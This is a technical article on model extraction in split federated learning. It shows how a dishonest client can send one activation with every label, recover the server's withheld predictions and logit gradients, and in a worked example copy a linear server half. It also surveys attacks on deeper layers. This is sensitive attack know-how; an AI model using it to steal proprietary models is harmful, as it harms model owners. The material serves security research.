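# Stealing the server's half of a split model from the gradients it returns

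## How split training works and what a client can see

Split learning trains one neural network across two parties. A client, such as a hospital or a phone, computes the first layers of the network on its own data, and a server computes the rest. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, set out the first training protocol of this kind, with health care and finance in mind. They wanted the client to keep its raw data, and the server to control the architecture and keep some of the parameters needed to run the finished model, so the secrecy of the server's half was a design goal from the start.

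Split training also requires less computation from each client than federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the network. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reported that, in an image-recognition task with 100 clients, the load per client was about 0.15 teraflops with split learning and 29.4 teraflops with federated learning.

Model extraction means copying or imitating a model using its responses to queries. A server in split learning can withhold the model's predictions from clients, but it normally has to send gradients, because the clients' layers cannot learn without them. The question here is whether a client can use those gradients to rebuild the server's layers.

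### Layers, loss and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a list of biases *b* and applies a fixed non-linear function *g*, so its output is *g*(*Wa* + *b*). A common choice for *g* is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A layer's output is called its activation and is the input to the next layer. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

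The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

A gradient is a list of derivatives. Each one measures how much the loss would change if one number in another list, such as a layer's weights or its input, changed slightly. Gradient descent trains a model by computing the gradient with respect to the weights and moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

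Backpropagation computes these gradients. It starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule. At each layer it computes the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which is used to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which is used to compute the gradients of the layer before. In split learning, the server sends the client the gradient with respect to the input of the server's first layer.

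### One training step

In the original protocol, clients trained one at a time while the others sat idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) introduced split federated learning (SFL), in which clients work in parallel and an averaging step from federated learning keeps their models in sync. Here *C* is the client half of the model and *S* is the server half. The cut layer is the last layer of *C*. One training step runs as follows.

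1. The client takes a batch of inputs *x* with labels *y* and runs it through its own layers, which gives the activation *A* = *C*(*x*). It sends *A* and *y* to the server.
2. The server runs *A* through its layers, gets the predictions *S*(*A*), and computes the loss *L* from the predictions and the labels.
3. The server backpropagates from the loss to the cut. It uses the gradients of its own weights to update *S*, and it sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, ∂*L*/∂*A*.
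4. The client continues the backpropagation from ∂*L*/∂*A* through its own layers and updates *C*.
5. Once per round, a separate machine that Thapa and colleagues call the fed server averages the clients' copies of *C*, giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends the average back to all of them.

Gupta and Raskar showed that splitting the network does not change the outcome of training under their protocol. Running the two halves in sequence computes the same function as running the whole network, and by the chain rule the two backward passes give the same gradients as a single pass through the whole network. The exchange has changed little since, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) describes split learning as a client uploading intermediate features and a server returning gradients.

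| Quantity | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs *x* | sees | does not see |
| Labels *y* | sees | sees |
| Activation *A* | sees | sees |
| Weights of the client half | sees | sees only if it also does the averaging |
| Weights of the server half | does not see | sees |
| Predictions *S*(*A*) and the loss | does not see | sees |
| Gradient ∂*L*/∂*A* | sees | sees |

SFL comes in two versions, and the difference matters to anyone trying to learn about *S* from repeated queries. In the first version, the server runs a separate copy of its half for each client and averages the copies at the end of a round. In the second, it keeps a single copy, takes the clients in random order and updates the weights after each one, so each client's queries go through slightly different layers from the previous client's.

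### Why a server would withhold predictions

Trained models are expensive to produce. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cited a model of 340 million parameters trained on hardware that cost 61,000 US dollars, and added that the search for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final run. Collecting the data adds to the expense. Extraction also creates a security risk. The US standards institute NIST (2025) says it is often a step toward other attacks, because someone who holds a model's weights can search them for weaknesses at leisure. For example, an attacker can craft adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them) on the copy and then use them on the original.

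Ordinary federated learning does not protect a model from theft, because every participant downloads all of it. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that a free-rider can join, contribute nothing and leave with the latest version. SFL prevents this by keeping *S* on the server. It can also block the usual extraction method, which is to send a model many inputs and train an imitation on its answers, because none of the five steps above requires the server to reveal *S*(*A*).

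To measure how much protection a server gains by refusing to return predictions, Li and colleagues first tested three existing attacks with predictions switched on. The target was VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They varied the server depth *N*, the number of layers in the server half. Two of the attacks, CopyCat CNN and Knockoff, send in pictures from another source, record the answers and train a surrogate (the attacker's imitation of the server half) on the pairs. CopyCat uses only the predicted labels, while Knockoff uses the class probabilities. Given enough queries with pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, both attacks produced very accurate surrogates even when the server held a large share of the layers.

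The third attack, data-free extraction, uses no real pictures. A generator network produces inputs, and the surrogate learns to match the target's confidence scores on them. With 2 million queries, it reached high accuracy at *N* = 5. Copying the entire network with the same method was much harder than copying the server half alone, so part of the success came from the layers the attacker already had. The experiment covers only one architecture on one easy dataset, but it gives a server operator who wants to protect their half of the model good reason not to share its predictions.

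In 2020, Thapa and colleagues wrote that clients cannot infer the server's parameters, since they have access only to the gradients of their activations. They did not test this experimentally. They reasoned that a curious party would have to work out all the weights on the other side, which they considered highly unlikely if the layers are large. Gupta and Raskar had made a similar argument about a server trying to discover the client's weights. A fully connected layer with *N* outputs has at least *N*! orderings of its neurons, they argued, and searching through them for 4,096 neurons would take longer than the age of the universe.

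The counting argument is a weak defence against extraction. All those orderings compute the same function if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so an attacker can recover any one of them.

### The attacker

Li and colleagues assume the attacker is one of the clients, taking part in training and receiving the same information as the others. Their threat model specifies what this client knows and can do, and most of the direct evidence on this question is based on the same model of the attacker.

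The attacking client has white-box knowledge of the client half, meaning it knows the architecture and weights. This assumes very little, since the client runs those layers itself and receives newly averaged weights for them every round. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data.

The attacker has grey-box knowledge of the server's half, meaning it knows the architecture and the loss function but not the weights. The protocol does not give the client the server's architecture or loss function. In Gupta and Raskar's version, the server sends the client a description of only the client's own layers, and Vepakomma and colleagues present their version as sharing no model details. An attacker would have to guess the design of the remaining layers or learn it elsewhere, which is often feasible when a project builds on a well-known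 architecture and less so when the owner designed its own.

The attacker can make gradient queries, in which it sends an activation and a label and receives ∂*L*/∂*A*. It may choose both, so it can send the activation for one picture ten times with ten different labels, or with a label unrelated to the picture. It never receives logits, probabilities or predicted classes. NIST lists limits on the number of queries among the usual, though fallible, defences against extraction. Such limits are poorly suited to this setting because an honest client makes a gradient query with every batch it trains on.

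Li and colleagues also considered several cases for the data an attacker might have. The weakest attacker has only random noise, either because it is a free-rider or because it has no data resembling the task. Earlier work on data-free extraction had found that noise was a better choice than a drastically different dataset. A stronger attacker has a related dataset with different labels, such as CIFAR-100 when the task is CIFAR-10. The strongest has a small part of the real training data. From these assumptions they built five attacks, one of which does not use gradients.

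*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by an overlapping team, keeps the same attacker knowledge and the same ban on predictions. It considers only two data cases, an attacker with no training data and one with less than 2% of it. It also adds a rule for where the owner cuts the model. The client gets the fewest layers that still stop a server from reconstructing clients' pictures too well, so the owner cannot hide more of the model just by shortening the client half. Li, Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet deployed SFL in practice, so both the attacker and the victim are simulated.

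### In what sense the gradient is a side channel

The server sends ∂*L*/∂*A* for one purpose, which is to let the client improve its layers. The same numbers also depend on the weights that the server wants to hide. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

∂*L*/∂*A* = *J*ᵀ(*p* − *y*),

where *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, *y* is the label written as a list with a 1 at the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, and *J* is the matrix that records how much each logit changes when each entry of *A* changes. The hidden weights determine both *J* and *p*. If the server half were a single linear layer, *J* would simply be its weight matrix, and each gradient would be a weighted sum of that matrix's rows, with the prediction errors as the weights. In a deeper server half *J* changes from one activation to the next, and the relation between a gradient and any single weight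 becomes much harder to untangle.

In split learning, the server computes the gradient and sends it to the client on purpose, so "side channel" describes it only loosely. NIST's *side channel* entry defines the term by a program's nonfunctional characteristics, such as execution time or memory use, and by coincidental effects, such as power consumption or electromagnetic emanations. The gradient is neither, and it resembles a side channel only in that the client can use it in ways the server did not intend. The practical difference is large because an engineer can often shield a device or even out its timing without changing its function, whereas a server that stops sending gradients also stops training the client's half of the model.

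### What counts as a successful copy

Jagielski and colleagues gave the definitions that later work on extraction uses. Recovering the exact weights from a network's outputs is impossible in general, because multiplying the weights going into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The strictest sensible goal is functional equivalence, where the copy and the target give the same output on every possible input. For some two-layer networks, achieving this requires a number of prediction queries that grows exponentially with their width, and checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with the weights of both.

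Practical attacks have a lesser goal, either fidelity or accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs from a chosen distribution on which the copy and the target predict the same class. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy predicts the correct class, whatever the target predicts. A copy cannot be perfect on both measures if the target makes mistakes. If the target is right 90% of the time, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats all its errors and is also right 90% of the time, while a copy that never errs has a fidelity of only 90%. A thief who wants a working classifier cares about accuracy. Someone preparing adversarial examples cares more about fidelity, because examples made on the copy are more likely to work on the target if the two behave alike.

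A high fidelity score should be compared with a baseline. Jagielski and colleagues trained several imitations of one clothing-image classifier on the same answers, varying only the random elements of training. The models agreed on about 93% of test images, and fixing the starting weights and the order of the data barely raised the figure. Ordinary training on good data therefore produces considerable agreement, but seems to have an upper limit below 100%.

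Li and colleagues set functional equivalence aside as too difficult and measured accuracy and fidelity. Their surrogate takes its input from the real client half, so it has to imitate *S* only on activations that *C* can produce, which is easier than copying a network from scratch.

### When the client keeps the labels

So far, we have assumed that clients send their labels to the server. For a hospital, the label may be a patient's diagnosis, which is as sensitive as the scan itself. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore described a U-shaped configuration, in which the client holds the last layers of the network as well as the first. The server runs the middle layers and sends their output to the client. The client computes the loss using its private labels and sends a gradient back to the server. The server backpropagates through its own layers and returns the gradient at the first cut, as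 before.

The server has to send its outputs to the client, which needs them to compute the loss. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the server sends the logits, the same outputs that a ban on prediction queries would withhold. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the client also runs the last few layers, so it receives an intermediate activation and computes the prediction itself. In both versions, the client collects matching inputs and outputs of the server's layers, which are the data CopyCat and Knockoff use, and also receives gradients.

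A dishonest client can also choose the gradient *v* that it sends to the server. By the chain rule, the server replies with *J*ᵀ*v*, where *J* now describes the server's middle layers. If *v* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the reply would be one row of *J*, without the unknown prediction errors that obscure the gradient in the ordinary configuration. The configuration that keeps the clients' labels private therefore makes the server's layers less secret.

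Dai and colleagues address a different theft, in which a company supplies a proprietary model for networked cameras and a participant copies the half already on its device. They add a small signal to the gradients that the server returns, which embeds a hidden watermark in the client's layers so that the company can later prove where they came from. The watermark does not stop a client from imitating the server's layers.

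## Mathematical results on what a gradient reveals

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. Its gradient with respect to the input is *w* for every input, so a single gradient is enough to copy the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the simplest case of a wider problem, which arises when companies explain automated decisions with saliency maps. These maps show how strongly each part of an input affects the output, and they often come straight from the gradient. One of the paper's targets was a one-layer classifier for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. An attacker needs 784 queries, one per pixel, to identify the classifier from its outputs alone, but only one query if the gradient is also visible.

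If the model adds a constant *b*, its gradient is still *w*, which does not depend on *b*. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, ran regression experiments in which the learner had the exact gradient of a linear target and only had to learn the constant, which can be found from one output value.

A split-learning client receives the gradient of the loss, which is slightly less informative than the gradient of the output. Take a two-class model that turns *w*·*x* into a probability *q* for the positive class. If the label is positive, the loss is −ln *q* and its gradient is −(1 − *q*)*w*. The client does not know *q*, so one loss gradient reveals the direction of the weights but not their size.

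### An algorithm for two-layer networks

The main theorem of Milli and colleagues is about a network with one hidden layer of *h* ReLU units, *d* inputs, no biases and a single number as output:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ max(*a*ᵢ·*x*, 0).

Here *a*ᵢ is the list of weights going into unit *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight coming out of it. A unit is on when *a*ᵢ·*x* is positive and off otherwise. The boundaries between on and off divide the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell the same units stay on, so *f* is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over the units that are on.

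For example, suppose there are two inputs and two units, with *a*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₁ = 2, *a*₂ = (0, 1) and *w*₂ = −3. The cells are the four quadrants of the plane. At (−1, 1) only the second unit is on and the gradient is (0, −3). At (1, 1) both are on and the gradient is (2, −3). The difference, (2, 0), is *w*₁*a*₁. The algorithm finds such a difference for every unit.

1. Choose two random vectors *u* and *v* and consider the line *u* + *tv*. The line crosses each unit's boundary once.
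2. Query the gradient at the ends and the middle of a long segment of the line. If the gradients at the left end and the middle differ, there is a boundary in the left half, so keep that half. Otherwise keep the right half. Continue halving until the segment is so short that it very probably contains only one boundary.
3. Subtract the gradient at the left end from the gradient at the right end. Only one unit has switched, so the result is *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ if the unit switched on and −*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ if it switched off.
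4. Start again just to the right of that boundary, and repeat until all *h* units have been found.
5. Query the value of *f* at *h* points in one cell and at the negatives of those points. Solve the resulting 2*h* linear equations to find the signs.

With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm recovers a network that computes exactly the same function as the target, using *O*(*h* log(*h*/δ)) queries, or *O*(*h* log *h*) for a fixed chance of failure. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs. The network has *dh* + *h* weights and each gradient supplies only *d* numbers, so no method could use many fewer than *h* queries. An attacker with access only to outputs can run the same algorithm by estimating each gradient from *d* nearby output values, which takes about *d* times as many queries.

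The theorem assumes that each *a*ᵢ has length one and that no two of them lie along the same line. These assumptions exclude no networks, because rescaling weights and merging units can put any such network into this form. The theorem also assumes that the *a*ᵢ are linearly independent, meaning that no *a*ᵢ is a weighted sum of the others. This is a restriction, because it is possible only if there are no more hidden units than inputs. Linear independence guarantees that two different cells have different gradients. The binary search relies on this to rule out a boundary within a segment when the gradients at its two ends are equal.

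*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong without independence. A network with one input and three hidden units can output zero everywhere except on a small triangular bump, so its gradient is zero on both sides of the bump. A binary search that compares the gradients at the ends of a long segment with the gradient at its middle will return three zeros unless the middle falls on the bump, which gives no reason to search either half. Any method needs a number of queries roughly proportional to one over the bump's width. The paper also points out that independence cannot hold in overparameterised networks, which have more units than they need and are common in practice.

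The algorithm was a theoretical result, and Jagielski and colleagues noted that nobody had implemented it. In their own experiments, Milli and colleagues trained imitation models on both gradients and predictions.

### Whether the signs require predictions

Step 5 is necessary because the jump in the gradient does not show on which side of the boundary the unit is on. With a single input, max(*x*, 0) has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, while max(−*x*, 0) has slope −1 on the left and 0 on the right. Both slopes jump by 1 at zero, so an attacker who keeps only the jumps cannot tell the two functions apart. *Normal Alignment* (2026), a paper on recovering these signs, explains that the next layer can compensate for a positive scaling but not for a change of sign, because the change swaps the unit's on and off sides.

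Li and colleagues concluded from this that exact recovery was impossible in split federated learning. They wrote that "using gradient only can go no further than one layer", because finding the signs requires a prediction query, which the server in their setting does not allow. They therefore turned to approximate attacks.

The conclusion does not follow from Milli and colleagues' theorem. Their attacker receives the output along with every gradient, so they had no reason to do without it. In their network, however, the gradients already determine the outputs. Within a cell, *f*(*x*) is the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ·*x* over the units that are on, and the gradient is the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over the same units, so

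*f*(*x*) = *x*·∇*f*(*x*).

In the two-unit example, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, −3), and the output is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = −1. An attacker can compute all the function values in step 5 this way, without prediction queries. The ambiguity appears only because step 3 subtracts two gradients and discards the originals, which would easily distinguish slopes of 0 and 1 from slopes of −1 and 0.

This formula fails when the model has biases, but the gradients still determine the function up to one constant, because adding up the gradient along a path between two points gives the difference between the function's values at those points.

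These arguments concern the gradient of an output, but the client in split learning receives the gradient of a loss. As in the one-layer case, the loss gradient mixes the weights with an unknown prediction. The client can separate the two through its choice of labels.

### Querying one activation with every label

Take a server with two classes, and suppose that the client sends it the same activation twice, once with each label. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the rows of *J*, the matrix of logit derivatives introduced earlier, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the predicted probabilities. The two gradients are

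*g*₁ = *p*₂(*J*₂ − *J*₁) and *g*₂ = −*p*₁(*J*₂ − *J*₁).

The gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their lengths gives the model's prediction. If *g*₂ is nine times as long as *g*₁, the model assigns class 1 a probability of 0.9.

The same idea works for any number of classes *K*. If *e*ₖ is the list that represents label *k*, the formula given earlier for the gradient at the cut layer becomes

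*g*ₖ = *J*ᵀ(*p* − *e*ₖ).

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the factor in brackets, and *Uncertainty quantification in neural network classifiers* (2023) contains the same product, up to its sign, for gradients with respect to a model's parameters. Now multiply each *g*ₖ by the probability of class *k* and add the results. The probabilities sum to 1, and the sum of the *p*ₖ*e*ₖ is *p* itself, so

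Σₖ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ = *J*ᵀ(*p* − *p*) = 0.

Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) published this identity in another form in *Model-centric Data Manifold*. They showed that the gradients of a classifier's log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities, sum to zero. The two forms are equivalent because the loss for a label is minus its log-probability. They were studying the geometry of data as a classifier represents it, not model theft. The identity's use against a split-learning server is derived from the chain rule, and Li and colleagues did not test that use.

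The client knows all the *g*ₖ and wants to find *p*, so it looks for *K* weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients zero. The true probabilities satisfy both conditions. They are the only solution if the gradients have rank *K* − 1, meaning that *K* − 1 of them are linearly independent. The rank can never be *K*, because the identity makes the gradients linearly dependent.

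The client also learns about the weights. Subtracting one gradient from another cancels *p*:

*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ = *J*ₖ − *J*ⱼ.

The client can therefore obtain the exact difference between any two rows of *J* without knowing the prediction. It cannot obtain the rows themselves, because adding the same list of numbers to every row leaves all the gradients unchanged. This does not affect the copy's predictions, since softmax gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every logit. Attackers who see the probabilities face the same limit. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), which introduced the attack with generated inputs described earlier, notes that the logarithms of the probabilities give the logits only up to a constant that is the same for all classes but varies between pictures.

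After *K* gradient queries, the client has all the information about this activation that one prediction query would provide, plus the rate at which every logit difference changes around it. For CIFAR-10, this takes ten queries. Two of Li and colleagues' five attacks already query each input with every label, but they use the gradients for other purposes, such as building soft labels from the similarity between gradients.

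### A worked example

Suppose the activation has two entries and the server distinguishes three classes. At the activation the client chose, let the rows of *J* be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let *p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Only the server has these values.

The product *J*ᵀ*p* is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.4). To get the gradient for a label, the server subtracts that label's row of *J*:

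| Label sent | Calculation on the server | Gradient returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.4) − (1, 0) | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.4) − (0, 1) | (0.7, −0.6) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.4) − (1, 1) | (−0.3, −0.6) |

The client now solves for three unknown probabilities. The first entries of the gradients and the second entries give one equation each, and the probabilities must add up to 1:

- −0.3*p*₁ + 0.7*p*₂ − 0.3*p*₃ = 0
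- 0.4*p*₁ − 0.6*p*₂ − 0.6*p*₃ = 0
- *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ = 1

The first equation means that 0.7*p*₂ = 0.3(*p*₁ + *p*₃). Since *p*₁ + *p*₃ = 1 − *p*₂, this gives *p*₂ = 0.3. In the same way, the second equation becomes 0.4*p*₁ = 0.6(1 − *p*₁), so *p*₁ = 0.6. That leaves *p*₃ = 0.1, so the client has recovered the prediction that the server withheld.

If the server half is a single linear layer, these three queries are enough to copy it. Its logits are *WA* + *b*, and *J* is the weight matrix *W*. The client finds from the gradient differences that the second row of *W* minus the first is (−1, 1), and that the third minus the first is (0, 1). Suppose the activation was *A* = (2, 1). The probabilities show that the second logit is lower than the first by ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.693. The weights account for a difference of (−1, 1)·(2, 1) = −1, so the second bias must be 0.307 above the first. By the same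 calculation, the third bias is 2.792 below the first. The client can set the first row and the first bias to zero and fill in the others from these differences. The copy then gives the same probabilities as the server for every activation.

### Conditions for the calculation

**Rank.** The gradients have rank *K* − 1 exactly when the differences between the first row of *J* and each of the other rows are linearly independent. This requires the activation to have at least *K* − 1 entries, which most cut layers easily have when there are ten classes. The condition can still fail because of a narrow layer deeper in the server half. If a network with 1,000 classes passes everything through a layer of 512 units, *J* has rank at most 512, and many different lists of numbers satisfy the equations. The condition can also fail at a particular activation where most of the server's ReLU units are off.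 The client can check the rank from the gradients it has received, so it can tell when the answer is not unique.

**Fixed weights.** All *K* gradients must come from the same server weights. They do if the server half is frozen. During training the weights change, but in the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the server updates them only after processing a client's whole batch. A client can therefore put *K* copies of one activation into a single batch, each with a different label, and every copy will pass through the same weights. With ten classes, a batch of 128 fits the copies for twelve activations. If the server draws random numbers during the forward pass, each copy passes through a slightly different network and the identity no longer holds exactly. This happens with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units.

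**Free choice of labels.** The client must be able to attach any label to any activation. The ordinary protocol permits this because the server never sees the raw inputs and cannot independently check the labels. An honest client sends each activation with only its true label and receives one *g*ₖ, from which it cannot separate *J* from *p*. A server that already held the labels, or refused to process repeated activations, would prevent the direct version of the attack.

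To find the probabilities *p*, the client needs a separate gradient for each copy of the activation. If the server returned only the average of these gradients, the client would receive the single vector *J*ᵀ(*p* − 1/*K*), which is not enough to determine *p*. Clients normally get separate gradients because they need one for each example to continue backpropagation. When the loss is an average over the batch, every gradient shrinks by the same known factor, and the equations for *p* do not change.

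**No mixing between examples.** Some networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance across the batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples, and the gradient for each activation includes a contribution from all of their losses. Suppose the server is frozen and the client sends the same batch *K* times, changing only one example's label. The contribution from the other examples is the same each time, so it cancels when the client subtracts one gradient from another, and the client can still recover the row differences of *J*. That contribution does not cancel in the weighted sum, which now equals an unknown list of numbers instead of zero, so the client can no longer solve for *p* in this way. The problem does not arise if the server uses a fixed mean and variance, as networks normally do after training.

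The formula for *g*ₖ holds for cross-entropy loss with a softmax, and the attacker in Li and colleagues' threat model knows the loss function. The client can handle small variations in the loss, such as label smoothing, which replaces the label's 1 with a slightly smaller number and spreads the remainder over all the classes. The client's equations then give a slightly distorted *p*, which it can correct if it knows the amount of smoothing.

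**Numerical precision.** The calculation is mathematically exact, but computers round numbers, and this matters most when the model is very confident. With the same *J* as in the worked example and a prediction of *p* = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the gradients are (−0.001, 0.002), (0.999, −0.998) and (−0.001, −0.998). The client can easily tell that the model predicts class 1, because the gradient for that class is almost zero. But to find the two small probabilities, the client has to measure that gradient accurately, and an error of 0.001 would ruin the estimate.

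Results from other areas describe the same effect. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the matrix Σₖ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ*g*ₖᵀ, which measures how sensitive a classifier's predictions are to small changes in its input. The paper proves that the matrix's largest eigenvalue is at most the largest value of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) times the squared norm of *J*. The first factor is 0.25 when the top probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Grementieri and Fioresi found that the trace of the same matrix fell towards the end of training on MNIST, and they warned that the rank of such a matrix is hard to establish numerically.

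These findings understate the risk to a server operator because both measures weight each label's gradient by its probability, so the wrong labels hardly count once the model is confident. An attacker sends every label equally often, and the gradients for wrong labels remain large. The row differences of *J* do not depend on *p*, so confidence alone does not hide how the logits respond to the activation, although it does make the small probabilities harder to read.

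### From outputs to weights

Recovering *p* gives the client the class probabilities that the server had withheld, but each prediction takes *K* times as many queries. The client could then run an attack such as Knockoff, which needs only class probabilities. Only experiments can show how accurate the resulting copy will be. Recovering the server's weights is a different problem, and the mathematics depends on the number of layers.

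If the server half has two layers, Milli and colleagues' algorithm applies almost directly. The difference between two logits is the output of a two-layer ReLU network with the same hidden units. The client gets the gradient of this difference, *J*ₖ − *J*ⱼ, by subtracting two loss gradients. This gradient is constant within each cell, as the algorithm's binary search requires. The value of the difference is ln *p*ₖ − ln *p*ⱼ. A client that sends all *K* labels at each point therefore has both the gradients and the function values that the algorithm uses. If the network has no biases and meets the theorem's other assumptions, the client can recover a functionally equivalent server half in *O*(*Kh* log *h*) gradient queries. So Li and colleagues' limit of one layer is too low, even when predictions are blocked.

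Chen and colleagues removed most of the assumptions for networks with one hidden layer. Their algorithm allows biases and any number of hidden units, uses only outputs, and runs in time polynomial in the network's size and the required accuracy. It guarantees a copy whose squared error is small on average over normally distributed inputs, but not one with the original weights. Chen and colleagues showed that a bounded number of queries cannot recover those weights in general, because units can be almost identical and nearly cancel out. They also describe a follow-up to Milli and colleagues' work that covers two hidden layers, again under assumptions that exclude such near-cancellation.

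Pukdee and colleagues studied pairs of networks with one hidden layer whose gradients differ by at most τ almost everywhere. In the simplest case, with one hidden unit in each network, they proved that either the two units have the same boundary and nearly the same outgoing weight, or both outgoing weights are smaller than τ. Close agreement between gradients therefore forces the hidden units to agree, except for units with little effect on the output. This is relevant to a client that trains a surrogate to match gradients, but the result assumes agreement across the whole input space, and the client can check agreement only at the activations it has queried.

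Some attacks on deeper networks use the same jumps in the gradient and work in practice, but without a guarantee of success. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) showed that when exactly one ReLU unit switches, *J* changes by a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. If the unit is in the first layer, that vector is its incoming weights, up to scale and sign. The paper estimated *J* by subtracting the outputs at nearby points, which magnifies rounding errors. A split-learning client would instead get the row differences of *J* from backpropagation. The change in those differences is also a rank-one matrix whose rows are multiples of the same vector, unless the unit affects all the logits equally. The client also has full control over the input to the server's first layer, because it can send any activation.

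The attacks then work through the network one layer at a time. Units that are off in one layer hide the corresponding weights in the next, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several places. In some cells, the recovered layers pass on too few independent directions to determine the next layer's weights. The attacker also has to find the sign of every unit. An earlier attack tried every combination, which means 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for a layer of 256 units.

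*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) presents a much faster way to recover the signs. Its main method makes a small change to the input that strongly affects one chosen unit. The change passes through that unit to the output only if the unit is on. By comparing changes in opposite directions at about 200 points per unit, the attack found nearly all the signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, using special methods for the first and last layers. The whole calculation took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The attack works with softmax probabilities as well as logits, so it could use the values of *p* that a client recovers.

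Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed unlimited numerical precision in their analysis. In practice, their attack needed 64-bit arithmetic, and attacks on much deeper networks would probably need more precision. They described the attack as a heuristic that can fail in unlucky cases, such as when a unit almost never switches. It applies to ReLU and similar functions made of straight pieces, but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Abad and colleagues recovered weights better at 32-bit precision, but had trouble telling whether two nearby points were in the same cell.

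Attackers who see only the predicted class have extracted much smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete extractions of trained networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of normally distributed inputs. A split-learning client that recovers *p* has much more information per point than these attackers did, but no one has proved that this is enough to extract a deep server half of realistic size.

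Training makes the task even harder because the server's weights change between batches. The client can recover *p* from a single batch, before the weights change. A layer-by-layer attack has to choose each query based on earlier answers, so it needs the weights to stay fixed over a very large number of batches.

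## Experiments in which gradients come together with predictions

Most experiments on how much gradients help an attacker come from explainable AI, where a service returns an explanation with each prediction. If the explanation is a plain saliency map, the user receives the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. A split-learning client also receives gradients from layers it cannot inspect, but they are gradients of the loss, and the client receives no predictions.

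### What the attacker knows and what the service returns

Papers on extraction usually describe an attacker as white-box or black-box. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that these labels conflate *model knowledge*, which is what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data, with *interface disclosure*, which is what the deployed system returns. An attacker who queries a service for saliency maps may know nothing about its weights, and so count as black-box, yet the gradients can be far more useful for training a copy than class labels.

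The distinction also helps in split federated learning, where a server operator can change what the interface returns but cannot stop a client from knowing its own layers. Oksuz and colleagues did not apply it to this case because they excluded gradients that are exchanged during distributed training rather than provided as explanations.

They also give a rule for measuring how much an explanation contributes to an attack. The contribution is the difference between the attacker's results with and without the explanation, given the same predictions, background knowledge and query budget. Many studies do not allow this comparison because they also change the query strategy or the copy's architecture.

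*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. It tests Autolycus, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues on classifiers for tabular data. Autolycus uses LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score how strongly each feature affected a prediction, and makes new queries by changing the features with the highest scores. When Magara and colleagues changed random features instead, the attack did better on average across 30 combinations of dataset and model, by 0.16 percentage points compared with SHAP and 0.64 compared with LIME.

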